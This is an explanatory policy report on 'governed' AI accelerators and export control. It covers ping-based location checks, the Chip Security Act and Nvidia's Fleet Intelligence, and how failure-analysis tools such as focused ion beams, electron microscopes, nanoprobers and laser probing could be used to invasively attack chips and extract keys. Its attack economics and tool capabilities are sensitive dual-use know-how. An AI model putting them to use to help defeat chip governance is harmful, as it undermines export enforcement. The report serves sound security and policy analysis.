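# Failure-analysis equipment and expertise as the basis for invasive attacks on chips

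## What is a governed chip, and why does failure-analysis equipment matter to its security?

A governed chip is an AI accelerator with built-in functions that report on, limit or license its use. An accelerator is a processor, such as one of Nvidia's data-centre GPUs, that companies use to train and run AI models. The idea comes mostly from export control. The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced accelerators to China since 2022, but smugglers have moved large numbers of them there. A chip that could prove its location, or that stopped working for an unauthorised user, would do some of the enforcement that officials cannot.

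Failure analysis is the industrial work of finding out why a chip is defective, down to a single transistor or wire. Chipmakers own machines for it that can expose the circuit of a finished chip, image its wiring, cut and rejoin single wires, and measure single transistors. The same machines work just as well on a defect-free chip whose owner wants to get rid of its governance functions. The security of a governed chip therefore depends partly on who has these machines and who knows how to use them.

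### What the functions would do

Location checks are the furthest along. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), an interview from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), gives a modelled estimate that smugglers took over 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. In the interview, CSET researcher Jacob Feldgoise warned that nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected.

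Feldgoise and two colleagues compared ways to locate an exported chip: physical, mail-in and video inspections, inventory software, and several kinds of geolocation. They assessed whether each was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspection and ping-based location verification met all four criteria. Across more than 10 million simulated scenarios, physical inspection never caught more diverted chips per dollar than pinging did.

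Ping-based verification, as El Español explained in *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026), measures how long a signal takes to travel between a chip and several reference servers and back. No signal travels faster than light, so the time sets a maximum distance. Light covers about 200 kilometres of optical fibre in a millisecond, so a chip whose reply completes the round trip in ten milliseconds is at most 1,000 kilometres of cable away. The owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem nearer. For that reason, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, rated such checks harder to fake than GPS. It also rated them much less precise than GPS, but precise enough for export enforcement.

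All of this assumes that the reply came from the chip in question. Cryptography has to provide that assurance, and it depends on the security of the silicon. According to the CafeF article *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag*, which relayed reporting by The Register, Nvidia installs a digital certificate in every data-centre GPU during manufacture. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software collects readings such as power draw, temperature and network delay, signs them with the chip's credentials and sends them to an Nvidia server for checking. Anyone who extracted the secret behind that signature could have a computer in Singapore reply in place of a GPU in Shenzhen.

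Other functions go beyond reporting. Semiconductor Engineering, in *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, noted that mature methods can also restrict where a chip works. A usage limit would cap what the chip does, such as how many other chips it may join in one cluster. A licence would let it run at full speed only while it holds a current permission from the maker or a government. Besides a secret key, these functions need circuitry or permanent code that enforces the rule and that the owner cannot change. A governed chip must therefore prevent its owner from reading the key or altering the enforcement mechanism.

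### Where the proposals stand

Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in both chambers of Congress in May 2025. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the original Senate version covered chips under ECCNs 3A090 and 4A090 (Export Control Classification Numbers, the codes that determine how US export rules treat an item). Its possible mechanisms included export certificates, periodic check-ins with a server and software authentication. On 26 March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee announced that it had advanced the bill (*Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026). The legislative tracker FastDemocracy records the vote as 42 to 0 (*Chip Security Act*, 2025).

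The committee's text of the Chip Security Act requires less than the phrase "governed chip" suggests. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a critical reading by someone who disclaims any legal training, reproduces the important clauses. A "chip security mechanism" may be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, and periodic on-site audits also count. The Commerce Department chooses which mechanism to require and has up to a year after enactment to impose the first requirement. By Rehman's count, stronger mechanisms might not become compulsory for about four years. If the department chose only audits, it would satisfy the law without any governance function in the silicon, and failure-analysis equipment would not help anyone defeat an inspector's count of the servers.

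The same text mandates a rule requiring firms to report evidence of tampering, including efforts to "disable, spoof, falsify, manipulate, mislead, or circumvent" the mechanism. The rule would do little against an owner who tampers in private.

By early December 2026 the act was close to becoming law. Citing anonymous sources, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that Senate Banking Committee Chairman Tim Scott had approved its inclusion in the annual defence authorisation bill, the last approval it needed, with minimal changes. The final text was not yet out and neither chamber had voted on it, but Congress has passed the defence bill every year for half a century. She wrote that the act will direct the Commerce Department to require a location-tracking or inventory-monitoring mechanism for advanced AI chips that go abroad.

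Until recently, it was disputed whether the technology was ready. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, wrote in March that the tracking mandates were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, recalled Nvidia's people telling him in technical discussions that of course they could do it. These assurances were not in writing, and Nvidia did not comment.

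On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require some AI cloud providers outside the United States to run Fleet Intelligence, a tool that already covered more than 100,000 GPUs, as CBS News reported in *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. Nvidia will also check customers' sites after delivery, a plan that Udinmwen (2026), in *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, described as sending inspectors. These requirements are conditions of sale, so they bind customers who want to keep buying. A smuggler can leave the software off, but the chip then goes missing from the records, which gives investigators a lead.

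Neither the act nor Nvidia's programme, as reported, would stop a chip from working for an unauthorised user. Usage limits and licences remain proposals. An owner would gain more from defeating them than from defeating a location report, because limits and licences would take away computing power the owner has paid for.

### The owner as the attacker

Most computer security deals with an intruder who comes in over a network, while the defender controls the machine and can monitor it for odd behaviour, patch it or shut it down. With a governed chip, the attacker controls the hardware. They bought the chip, possibly from a smuggler, keep it in a private building and supply its electricity. They can disconnect it from every network, ruin a few spare units for practice and work unobserved for months.

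Companies in other industries have for decades had to protect devices from the customers who hold them. *Tamper resistance and hardware security* (Skorobogatov, 2014), lecture slides by a hardware-security researcher at Cambridge, gives examples including pay-television smartcards, licence dongles, electricity meters and game consoles. *Physical Attacks on Tamper Resistance* (Skorobogatov, 2011), a talk to a US Army Research Office workshop, concluded that "given enough time and resources any protection can be broken". That is one expert's judgement, though a widely shared one, and it leaves open how much time and how many resources are needed, which is what matters for export enforcement. Feldgoise argues for location checks partly because they would force smugglers to spend money on getting round them, though he called the resulting deterrence unknowable.

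### Three kinds of physical attack

Specialists classify physical attacks on chips by how far they intrude. A non-invasive attack leaves the package closed and observes or disturbs the chip from outside, for instance through its power consumption. It is cheap and normally leaves no trace. A semi-invasive attack opens the package but leaves the circuit intact, and typically uses light to observe or disturb it. An invasive attack opens the package and physically touches, cuts, images or probes the circuit. It costs the most and marks or destroys the chip, and Skorobogatov credits it with "almost unlimited capabilities to extract information". Laser probing, which reads a circuit from the way it reflects infrared light, is a borderline case. It can leave the circuit intact, but this report counts it as invasive because it requires an opened package and a machine from a failure-analysis laboratory.

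A sensible attacker uses the easiest method that works, which is often not the invasive one. Skorobogatov's 2011 talk compared all three kinds of attack on the same target, a "secure" FPGA made by Actel. An FPGA is a chip whose circuit the customer configures after purchase, and the attacks sought the key that protects the customer's design. After an initial study of between a week and a month, the invasive method took one day. A laser that induced errors took an hour. Commercial equipment for analysing power consumption took between ten minutes and an hour, with the package still closed. The chip was a 130-nanometre design with weaknesses specific to it, so these times can't be applied to a current accelerator. The order is still a useful warning that failure-analysis equipment becomes the bottleneck only after a designer has closed the easier routes.

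### What invasive work involves

Once those routes are closed, an invasive attack goes through much the same stages as the diagnosis of a faulty chip. The attacker first opens the package with chemical or mechanical equipment, which is the most ordinary equipment in the laboratory. The next step is to expose the circuit, which on a modern chip lies between a thick stack of metal wiring and the bulk of the silicon. The fine work is done with a focused ion beam (FIB), a machine that steers a narrow beam of ions to cut away or deposit material at nanometre scale. A plasma FIB, which usually uses xenon ions, removes larger volumes much faster but less finely.

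Attackers use microscopes to locate the target. A scanning electron microscope (SEM) images a surface by scanning it with electrons, and a transmission electron microscope (TEM) passes electrons through a very thin slice to show finer detail. Many laboratories use a dual-beam system, which combines a focused ion beam (FIB) for cutting with an electron beam for imaging. In the last stage, attackers read or alter the target. A nanoprober places microscopic needles on individual transistors or contacts to measure them, laser probing reads the circuit while it runs, and the FIB can cut a wire or add a new one.

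The 2011 and 2014 slides also show why the attacker needs machines of this class. Twenty-odd years ago, an attacker could do a lot with a microscope, a set of fine needles and a laser cutter. But the needles are of limited use once features shrink to 0.35 micrometres (350 nanometres), and a laser cutter reaches only the second layer of metal. AI accelerators have many more layers than that and are made on process nodes that manufacturers name in single-digit nanometres. (A process node is a generation of chip manufacturing; the names no longer equal any physical dimension.) Hobbyist equipment no longer works on chips this small, but the chip industry's own tools do, because the industry has to be able to examine what it makes. Skorobogatov says that reverse engineering requires the technology that semiconductor manufacturers use, and gives the attacker similar capabilities.

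### Who could do it

D. G. Abraham and colleagues at IBM introduced the classic three-level ranking of attackers in 1991. Clever outsiders are intelligent but know little about the system and have modest equipment, so they tend to exploit existing weaknesses. Knowledgeable insiders have specialist training and experience, some understanding of the design, and often access to good tools. Funded organisations can assemble teams of specialists, pay for the most advanced equipment, and recruit knowledgeable insiders if necessary.

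The IBM group also ranked protection from zero to high. In Skorobogatov's version, high-end smartcards and secure FPGAs sit one step below the top. The equipment to break them exists but is expensive to buy and operate, and an attack takes months to years. At the top level, which is for military and bank equipment, a team of specialists must find a new attack. He stressed that the levels are relative, that some products sold as very secure have flaws, and that technical progress keeps making known attacks cheaper.

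For now, invasive attacks on advanced chips take the resources of a funded organisation. For governed chips, that means states, large technology and semiconductor companies, and perhaps smuggling networks with enough money at stake. This can change, because the three classes of attacker differ largely in money and access, and an outsider who can rent a laboratory by the hour gains part of the funded organisation's advantage.

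### Class breaks and per-chip attacks

A successful attack on one chip matters more if it carries over to others. A class break is an attack on one unit whose result defeats every unit of the same design. Skorobogatov's talk gives the example of Actel's latest generation of flash-based FPGAs, which all shared one secret factory key. Anyone who recovered the key from a single chip could access hidden functions and customers' confidential data across the whole generation. Skorobogatov proposed recovering the key by measuring the chip from outside, but if a FIB had been the only way to get it, one successful session would have done the same damage.

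A per-chip attack must be repeated in full on every chip. If each of those FPGAs had held a different key, the initial weeks of study would still have been needed only once, but every unit would have needed its own day with the FIB and the probing station. At that rate, one set of equipment would need more than 27 years to attack 10,000 chips, and the estimated 450,000 smuggled accelerators would keep over 1,200 sets busy for a year. An attack on a current accelerator is unlikely to take as little as a day. Invasive work also often destroys the chip, so an owner who wants the accelerator to keep working has a harder job than one who only wants to extract a secret.

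Giving every chip its own key is therefore the obvious precaution, but it is not enough. Chips of one design also share their circuit layout and much of their permanent code. An attacker who takes a few units apart may find a mistake there that software can exploit on all the rest, without anyone repeating the invasive work.

Even a partial government restriction on these machines would limit per-chip attacks, because each FIB an adversary lacks reduces the number of chips it can unlock. To prevent a class break, the restriction would have to keep the adversary away from every suitable machine, including any in a rented laboratory in a third country, for as long as the research takes.

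## What can ion beams and electron microscopes do to an advanced chip?

Attacking a modern accelerator requires both a focused ion beam and an electron microscope, because visible light cannot resolve the chip's wires and the attacker rarely has the maker's layout. The capabilities of these machines on the newest chips depend on how fine their beams are, how deep they reach, what they damage on the way and how long they take.

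The gates and wires on a "5 nm" class chip are spaced much further apart than the name suggests. The gates repeat about every 50 nanometres (the gate pitch) and the tightest wires about every 30 (the metal pitch). A wire in the densest layer is therefore about 15 nanometres wide, with a gap of about the same size beside it. The wires get wider towards the top of the stack, where power wires can be micrometres across. Much of the disagreement about what a FIB can do to such a chip is about which layer it has to reach.

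### How a gallium beam cuts and rewires

Gallium melts just above room temperature, which makes it easy to use as an ion source. In a gallium FIB, a film of the liquid metal coats a sharp needle. A strong electric field pulls the film into a cone and tears ions from its tip, and charged electrodes focus the ions into a beam that sweeps over the chip. *Roadmap for focused ion beam technologies* (Höflich, Hobler and colleagues, 2023), a survey by specialists from across the field, describes gallium as still the most used source. It is steady, and it is bright, meaning that a lot of current comes out of a tiny area in nearly one direction.

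An ion-beam machine usually accelerates each ion through 30,000 volts, so the ion hits the surface hard enough to knock atoms loose, a process called milling. As a rule of thumb, a gallium beam removes about a quarter of a cubic micrometre of silicon per nanocoulomb of charge, so the milling speed is proportional to the beam current.

The same beam can also deposit material if a nozzle releases a gas over the chip. The gas breaks down where the ions land and leaves tungsten or platinum as a conductor, or silicon dioxide as an insulator. Other gases react with the chip and speed up the cutting, or make the beam cut one material faster than the one next to it. An engineer can therefore cut a wire inside a finished chip, lay a new one and insulate it from its surroundings.

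Chip designers use circuit edit, which changes the wiring of a finished chip with an ion beam, to try out a correction before paying for new wafers. *Exploring Neon GFIS Nano-Machining Applications in Circuit Edit*, by Tan, Hallstein and colleagues, dates the practice at Intel to 1989. According to *Single digit nm Circuit Edit* (2020), an application note from EAG Laboratories, which sells the service, an edit takes hours, while a new batch of wafers takes six to eight weeks. The firm also repeats proven edits on hundreds of chips so that customers have samples to test. An attack that had to be repeated on every chip would need the same service on a much larger scale.

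### What limits a gallium beam

Thermo Fisher's *Semiconductor circuit edit and circuit prototyping* lists an ion-beam imaging resolution of 2.5 nanometres for the Centrios HX, a machine built only for circuit edit, and 3.5 nanometres for the plainer Centrios. R&D World reported that the HX reaches 2.5 nanometres at a current of 250 femtoamperes, which is only about 1.6 million ions a second. By the rule of thumb above, that beam would need six months to dig a pit ten micrometres on each side. At its maximum current of 50 nanoamperes, the same machine would need about 80 seconds, but the beam would be much blunter. Operators therefore open a window with the coarse beam and keep the fine one for the last cut.

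Even the fine beam makes a hole much wider than itself, because some ions stray from the centre and the atoms they knock out have to escape up the hole. According to EAG Laboratories, the smallest hole that 2020 equipment could make was 100 by 100 nanometres and up to two micrometres deep, 20 times its width. In the densest layer of a 5 nm-class chip, a hole that wide would span about three wires or two gates. The firm wrote that on most 20 and 28 nm designs it was already impossible to make a hole small enough to reach the target directly, so its engineers relied on specialised techniques.

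In 2010 Scott, Lundquist and Malik estimated in *Novel Pulsed Spot Milling Technique to Extend Gallium Ion Beam Technology* that a line pitch just under 100 nanometres required a spot smaller than 5 nanometres. If that ratio still holds, a 30-nanometre pitch requires a spot of about 1.5 nanometres, smaller than any gallium machine described here can produce. Beam drift is a further problem, for which the 2011 review *Focused Ion Beam Circuit Edit* set a target of less than two to three nanometres a minute. At two nanometres a minute, uncorrected drift would move the beam from one wire to the next in 15 minutes at a 30-nanometre pitch.

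Ion beams also damage the chip. Ions that do not knock atoms out lodge in the chip, where they disorder the crystal and leave gallium behind. The beam also removes some materials faster than others. According to a 2025 article in the trade magazine Electronic Device Failure Analysis, tungsten mills much more slowly than copper or aluminium, so a tungsten plug shields the material beneath it from the beam and leaves an uneven face.

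Ion damage matters more in recent transistors. Thermo Fisher's *Semiconductor Advancement and Time-To-Market Enhanced with New Circuit Edit Solution* explains that FinFETs, whose channel is a thin upright fin, have thinner insulating layers, and a stray ion alters their behaviour more easily. A slower beam penetrates less but is harder to focus. Ions leave the source with slightly different energies and so focus at different points, which blurs a slow beam more than a fast one. According to Höflich and colleagues, beams below 2,000 volts fall furthest short of the performance users want.

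### Finer beams

Neon and helium ions are lighter than gallium ions and come from a sharper source, a cooled needle that ends in three atoms. Höflich and colleagues give a resolution of 4 nanometres for neon and half a nanometre for helium. They cite neon trenches 14 nanometres wide, about the width of one wire in the densest layer of a 5 nm-class chip. Editing test circuits with neon changed their timing no more than editing with gallium did, and sometimes less.

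Helium and neon beams cut slowly because their sources deliver at most about 0.15 nanoamperes, several hundred times less than a gallium source, and each ion removes less material. For that reason, *Performance predictions of a focused ion beam* (2014) judged helium and neon better for imaging than for machining. Their ions also travel deep and can leave defects and gas bubbles far below the surface. The three-atom tip lasts between a few days and a few weeks before the user has to form a new one, while Thermo Fisher quotes 1,000 hours for the gallium source in its Centrios. Time on a neon machine is therefore more expensive, and neon makes sense only for the last and smallest cut.

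Another candidate uses caesium atoms that lasers have cooled almost to absolute zero. Ions made from these atoms have nearly equal energies, so they focus well even in a slow beam. Intel presented such cold beams at a 2017 symposium of AVS, a vacuum-science society, as an emerging technology that it was examining to keep pace with shrinking chips. Engineers have since used a caesium beam to make working edits on Intel's 10 nm processors. Höflich and colleagues put the resolution of cold-atom sources at 4.9 nanometres and their current at up to 25 nanoamperes, far more than neon sources provide, but add that they are complicated to build and handle.

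### Faster beams

A plasma FIB draws its ions from ionised gas and reaches beam currents of about 2,500 nanoamperes, compared with 100 for gallium. By the rule of thumb, a gallium beam at full current would take 46 days to clear a square millimetre to a depth of 100 micrometres. A xenon plasma beam would take under two days, and probably less, since a xenon ion is heavier and removes at least as much material as a gallium ion. Xenon is also chemically inert, so it does not react with the sample or collect along the boundaries between metal grains as gallium can. But the plasma beam's spot is 20 to 100 nanometres wide, too broad to cut a single wire in the lowest layers cleanly.

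The xenon plasma beam is particularly well suited to two jobs, the first of which is getting through packages. An AI accelerator sits beside stacks of memory chips on a shared base, and the connections between them are large by chip standards and buried deep. In its 2017 account at AVS, Intel assigned xenon plasma machines the bulk work on package connections, on the vertical conductors that pass through a whole chip, and on upper wiring. *Package-Level Circuit Editing of Copper Technology WLP Devices Using PFIB*, a paper in ASM International's *51st International Symposium for Testing and Failure Analysis* (2025), covers edits to the package's own wiring.

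The second is delayering, stripping a chip evenly, one layer at a time, so that an instrument can examine each layer. Thermo Fisher's *Growing need for semiconductor nanoprobing* credits plasma delayering, combined with electrical measurement by nanoprober, with raising the success rate of physical failure analysis on the most advanced logic chips from under 5% to over 90%. The size of that increase is somewhat doubtful because the company sells the equipment for both steps.

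### Two beams in one machine, and a laser

An ion beam mills away the sample as it images it. A dual-beam system adds an electron column pointed at the same spot, so the operator can watch the cut, stop at the right layer and inspect the result without moving the sample. Thermo Fisher's *Focused ion beam scanning electron microscopes for precision defect analysis* dates the gallium version to about 30 years ago and names the preparation of thin slices for the TEM as its most common use. The system can also alternate between cutting and imaging hundreds of times, which gives a computer enough pictures to reconstruct the volume in three dimensions. Most failure-analysis laboratories buy a dual-beam system because it does most of what they need from a FIB. Some circuit edit is still done on dedicated machines with special gas systems and infrared cameras that see through silicon. In August 2023,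 a council of specialists writing in *Electronic Device Failure Analysis* still listed a dual-beam machine with all of those features as something it would like to have.

Several manufacturers now add a laser to the ion beam. Höflich and colleagues describe a single setup in which the laser removes large volumes and the ion beam does the fine shaping. Laser pulses that last a few hundred femtoseconds (a femtosecond is a millionth of a nanosecond) vaporise material before much heat can spread. In April 2026, DIGITIMES reported a claim that a femtosecond laser platform from the Czech maker Tescan speeds up sample preparation by as much as five times "under specific application conditions", which is the vendor's best case. For an attacker, a laser shortens the hours of digging through package and silicon but does not improve precision at the bottom of the hole.

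The table compares the beams with a 5 nm-class chip. The data on beam sizes, currents, fine cuts and deposits come from Höflich and colleagues, and the size of the gallium hole comes from EAG Laboratories. The removal rates are estimates for silicon without gas assistance, based on the rule of thumb.

| Beam | Finest beam | Finest cut or deposit | Highest current | Silicon removed per second at that current | Against gates every 50 nm and wires every 30 nm |
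|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallium | 2–2.8 nm | Hole 100 nm wide; deposits of 20–30 nm | 100 nA | About 25 µm³ | Hole spans three wires or two gates |
| Xenon plasma | 20–100 nm | Suited to bulk removal | 2,500 nA | 600 µm³ or more | Spot alone can cover three wires |
| Neon | 4 nm | Trench 14 nm wide | 0.15 nA | Under 0.04 µm³ | Trench is about one wire wide |
| Helium | 0.5 nm | Notches with a radius under 10 nm; deposits of 10 nm | 0.15 nA | Far under 0.04 µm³ | Finer than a wire, but very slow |
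| Femtosecond laser | Micrometres | Suited to bulk removal | Does not apply | Faster than any of the ion beams | Spot covers a hundred wires or more |

### What can be edited on a 5 nm-class chip

EAG Laboratories reports successful FIB edits at 7 nm for customers still developing their chips, contrary to the opinion that such editing stopped being feasible below 20 nm. The firm says its methods work on any node "provided an area with the proper geometries and clearances can be found". High in the wiring there is usually room for a 100-nanometre hole, and an edit there on a 5 nm-class chip is much like an edit on an older one. The condition is much harder to meet in the lowest layers, where the editor has to find a place where the right wire runs clear of its neighbours, and there may not be one.

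An ion beam can reach a chip's circuits from the front, through the metal stack, or from the back, through the silicon. Accelerators sit face down in their packages, so the bare back of the silicon points upwards, and an editor who thins it reaches the transistors and lowest wires first. EAG Laboratories says the back is frequently the most effective route, and increasingly so as chips gain layers. But this route also brings the beam closest to the transistors, where stray ions do the most harm.

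The specialists' council that wrote in Electronic Device Failure Analysis in 2023 was more pessimistic. It judged that existing electron and ion beams could no longer resolve the small features of advanced nodes, and it asked for better imaging, gases and deposition. The council wanted toolmakers to invest, so it had a reason to emphasize what was missing. EAG Laboratories, for its part, wanted customers and gave no success rate. An article for newcomers to the craft, published by ASM International in May 2023, acknowledges that nobody has a 100% success rate, including experts.

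The present difficulty of editing advanced chips may not last. *Bright focused ion beam sources based on laser-cooled atoms* (2015) called circuit edit on the next generation of chips "still a great uncertainty", but in 2020 EAG Laboratories was advertising it at 7 nm. A skilled editor with a current machine can probably change selected wires in a 5 nm-class chip, but can rarely, if ever, change an arbitrary wire in its lowest layers. The safety of a governed chip therefore depends partly on where its designer places the sensitive wires.

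One of the newest conference programmes, ASM International's *FIB Sample Preparation & Circuit Edit* (2026), lists a session held on 8 October in which all four talks were about preparing samples and none were about rewiring chips. Perhaps little such rewiring is happening, but chipmakers also have good reasons to keep quiet about how they repair unreleased products, so the lack of talks is weak evidence either way.

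Chipmakers are moving the power wiring from the front of the chip to the back, where it covers the transistors, and this makes the success of invasive attacks harder to predict. Semiconductor Engineering's *Backside Power Delivery Creates Fab Tool, Thermal Dissipation Barriers* reports that Intel already uses this design in its 18A process, which is in production, and that Samsung plans to use it at 2 nm. TSMC, which makes Nvidia's accelerators, will introduce it with its A16 process, after its first 2 nm generation, so accelerators made on TSMC's 5 nm- and 3 nm-class processes still have no power wiring covering the back.

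Once power wiring covers the back of the chip, it blocks the usual route for circuit edit. Engineers can no longer thin the silicon freely, because that would destroy the power supply, and infrared light no longer reaches the transistors. The 2023 council expected this to be the greatest challenge circuit edit faces. *Determining Optimal FIB Access Points using DFT-guided Simulation Data* (2026), an abstract for a talk given on 6 October, proposes going in from the front instead. A FIB would cut small holes through which an electron beam could read the signals. Chips for high-performance computing mostly have more than ten metal layers on that side, so the method uses simulation and the chip's built-in test data to work out where a hole would reach anything useful. In *Comprehensive Fault Isolation Technologies for the Gate-All-Around Transistor and Backside Power Delivery* (2025), Senger,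 Posada and colleagues, all at Intel, report a working method for locating faults in chips with backside power delivery.

Manufacturers needed a way past the lid to debug their own chips, and they have found one. The new method depends more heavily on FIBs than the old one did, and it also requires design data. Manufacturers already have that data, but an attacker has to steal it or reconstruct it with a microscope.

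### Mapping a chip with an SEM

Layout files also matter for ordinary editing. EAG Laboratories' machines overlay the designer's file on the ion image and use it to navigate. An attacker without the file has to strip a chip and image it layer by layer with an SEM. Each point the beam scans gives one pixel. Electrons are so light that the beam removes almost no material. But an SEM shows little below the surface, so each buried layer has to be exposed first, and this destroys the chip being imaged.

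An accelerator can measure around 800 square millimetres, or 8 × 10¹⁴ square nanometres. A pixel 5 nanometres on a side covers 25 square nanometres, so imaging one layer takes 3.2 × 10¹³ pixels. At 100 million pixels a second, the beam has to run for 320,000 seconds, or about 3.7 days. Moving the chip, refocusing and stitching together a huge number of separate pictures add considerably to that time. The specialists' council named stage movement and stitching among the things that need to improve.

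At that rate, imaging ten layers would take 37 days of beam time, and modern accelerators have more than ten layers. With 5-nanometre pixels, a 15-nanometre wire is only three pixels wide. Halving the pixel size would quadruple the time, to about 15 days a layer.

Multi-beam SEMs split the electron source into dozens of beams that image separate small tiles at the same time. At a combined billion pixels a second, ten times the rate assumed above, imaging one layer takes about nine hours and ten layers under four days. Stripping the layers evenly over the whole chip then becomes slower and riskier than imaging them. *Uniform, Large-Area Delayering for Microelectronic Device Analysis*, a paper at the 2025 symposium, describes a method for doing this, and its subtitle lists reverse engineering as one of the uses. There is no commercial multi-beam equivalent for ion beams yet. Höflich and colleagues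 describe a prototype that splits one ion beam into 43,000, and they want to see it developed further.

An attacker can often avoid imaging most of the chip, because a governance function occupies only a small part of it. Imaging a block of one square millimetre at the same pixel size takes under seven minutes a layer. The hard part is knowing which square millimetre to image, but an attacker has to work that out only once per design.

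### What a TEM adds

A TEM needs a slice of the chip thinner than about 100 nanometres, and its images can show rows of single atoms. Dual-beam systems cut these slices, increasingly without supervision, and the 2025 symposium included a paper on automated preparation of TEM samples from 3 nm FinFETs. Each slice shows only a few transistors, so the TEM is useless for mapping a circuit but very good at showing how one transistor is built or why one has failed. *Failure analysis on advanced logic devices*, a Thermo Fisher white paper by Kirby and Gu, describes the difficulties at nodes below 3 nm as significantly greater than any the industry has met before. In those chips the gate wraps around thin sheets of silicon, and the defects that matter can be a few atoms in size.

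An attacker would want a TEM mainly where an SEM image is misleading. Knechtel's *Hardware Security for and beyond CMOS Technology* (2021) describes how some designers camouflage circuits by changing the doping of a transistor (the small amounts of other elements that control how silicon conducts), so that two gates with different functions look alike from above. The specialists' council wrote that mapping doping in advanced chips takes a resolution finer than a nanometre. ZEISS's *ISTFA 2026* (2026) lists a talk for 8 October 2026 on imaging doped regions inside 5 nm FinFETs with a scanning TEM, by recording the current that its beam produces in the sample. Failure analysts want such images to find badly made transistors. On a camouflaged circuit, the same method might tell identical-looking gates apart, though only for the handful of transistors in each slice.

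## How do nanoprobers and lasers read a circuit?

Failure analysts use nanoprobers and laser probing stations to measure how well a transistor conducts or whether a memory cell holds a 0 or a 1. A microscope image shows where a chip's wires and transistors are, but not these electrical properties. Analysts nearly always have to take a chip apart before using a nanoprober, while a laser station works through the back of a chip that is still running.

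### Needles on single transistors

A transistor is a switch in which the voltage on one terminal, the gate, controls the current between two others, the source and the drain. A nanoprober's operator lands a needle on each terminal, varies the voltages and records the current. The curve gives the threshold voltage, at which the transistor turns on, and shows whether the transistor leaks when it should be off. Needles at the two ends of a wire can also reveal a break in it. *Real-World Snapshots vs. Theory* (Krachenfels, Ganji and colleagues, 2020) puts the limit for commercial stations at eight needles, enough for two transistors at a time.

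Many nanoprobers work inside a scanning electron microscope (SEM) so that the operator can watch the tungsten needles approach. But electrons from the microscope lodge in the chip's insulating layers and shift the transistors' threshold voltage. Marc Heinemann and Markus Reichel of the toolmaker SmarAct tested this by keeping the beam on a 22 nm transistor (*Electronic Device Failure Analysis* magazine, 2025). At 500 electronvolts, the threshold voltage shifted severely at once. At 200 and 100 electronvolts, it drifted measurably within a minute, about eight times faster at 200 than at 100, and the shift had not reversed several days later.

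Before that test, the two engineers had used position sensors and the design file to land the needles, taking only six images of 120 milliseconds each, and had found no significant change in the threshold. They had chosen a type of transistor that is unusually sensitive to the beam, and they noted that little data on newer chips is public. SmarAct sells the machine that lands the needles this way.

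Other nanoprobers image the chip with the tips of an atomic-force microscope instead of an electron beam. Each tip sits on a tiny springy arm that bends as the tip passes over a bump, and the instrument turns the bending into a map of the surface. The same tips then serve as electrical contacts. These nanoprobers work in ordinary air, and Heinemann and Reichel used one for their undamaged reference measurement.

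With either design, the needles have to reach contacts that lie just above the transistors, under all the wiring. Analysts therefore strip the wiring first, usually with a xenon plasma FIB. Kirby and Gu show this on a 5 nm device, from the tenth metal layer down to the contacts. The chip can then no longer run a program, because the stripped layers carried its power, its clock and every signal between its parts. Its working memory lost its contents when the power went off.

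The hardware itself survives. An attacker might, for example, use threshold voltages to tell apart camouflaged gates that look alike under an SEM. Kirby and Gu also describe cutting a trench around one logic cell (a group of transistors that performs one simple operation) so that the needles can test it without interference from its neighbours. An attacker could use this method to learn what an unfamiliar cell does, but not to read a key while the chip is using it.

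### Reading a running chip with infrared light

Silicon blocks visible light but transmits infrared at wavelengths above about 1,100 nanometres. An infrared laser can therefore reach the transistors of a face-down accelerator through the back of the chip, avoiding the metal on the other side. Laser voltage probing is the most common form of this technique, and EDFA Magazine (2024) called it the de facto standard for electrical fault analysis.

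When a transistor switches, the number of mobile charges inside it changes, which changes how much light the silicon absorbs. The laser beam passes through the transistor, bounces off the metal behind it and returns slightly brighter or dimmer. Ravikumar, Chin and colleagues (2022), in *Super-resolution laser probing of integrated circuits using algorithmic methods*, put the difference at only a few microwatts. Analysts therefore have to make the chip repeat the same test millions of times and average the signal.

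If the laser stays on one point, the reflection gives a waveform, which shows how the signal there changes over time. Thermo Fisher Scientific quotes a bandwidth of 7 gigahertz for its laser stations, well above an accelerator's clock rate of about 2 gigahertz. If the laser instead scans an area and a filter passes only one frequency, every transistor switching at that frequency appears as a bright spot on the resulting map.

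Neither mode shows a value that stays constant. To read such values, failure analysts developed laser logic state imaging. They add a slight ripple to the chip's supply voltage, which causes the light reflected from transistors that are switched on to ripple too, while those that are off appear dark in the image. A single sweep of the laser gives a snapshot of the stored values, as long as the circuit's state doesn't change during the sweep.

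The analyst must first know roughly where to point the laser, and two kinds of camera help with that. Photon emission microscopy records the faint infrared glow that transistors give off as they switch. The glow is so weak that Plin (2026), in *Shoot on (Core)Sight*, needed about 11 hours of imaging for each comparison on a microcontroller. The images narrowed the search, but he still had to test the candidate spots with a laser to find the right one. In thermal imaging, the analyst pulses the power and looks for places that warm up in step. This method is coarser because heat spreads. According to figures in EDFA Magazine, it spreads about 540 micrometres through silicon at 100 pulses a second and 54 at 10,000. *Quantum Diamond Microscopy for Non-Destructive Failure Analysis of an Integrated Fan-Out Package-on-Package* (2025) reports that in advanced packages the signals from several layers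 can overlap, which makes it hard to attribute a hot spot to any one layer.

Narrowing the search area first can still save a lot of time. In *Modulation to the Rescue*, Saß, Seifert and colleagues (2023) calculated that stepping a laser over an entire Intel H610 chipset, 8 by 12 millimetres, would take 111 days at a tenth of a second per position. Thermal and laser imaging together cut the area by about 90 to 98 per cent, which would leave between two and eleven days. To do this, the team had to build a circuit board that fed each of the chip's power supplies separately.

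### How small a detail a laser can resolve

The smallest distance that a lens can resolve is about half the wavelength divided by the numerical aperture:

d ≈ λ / (2 × NA)

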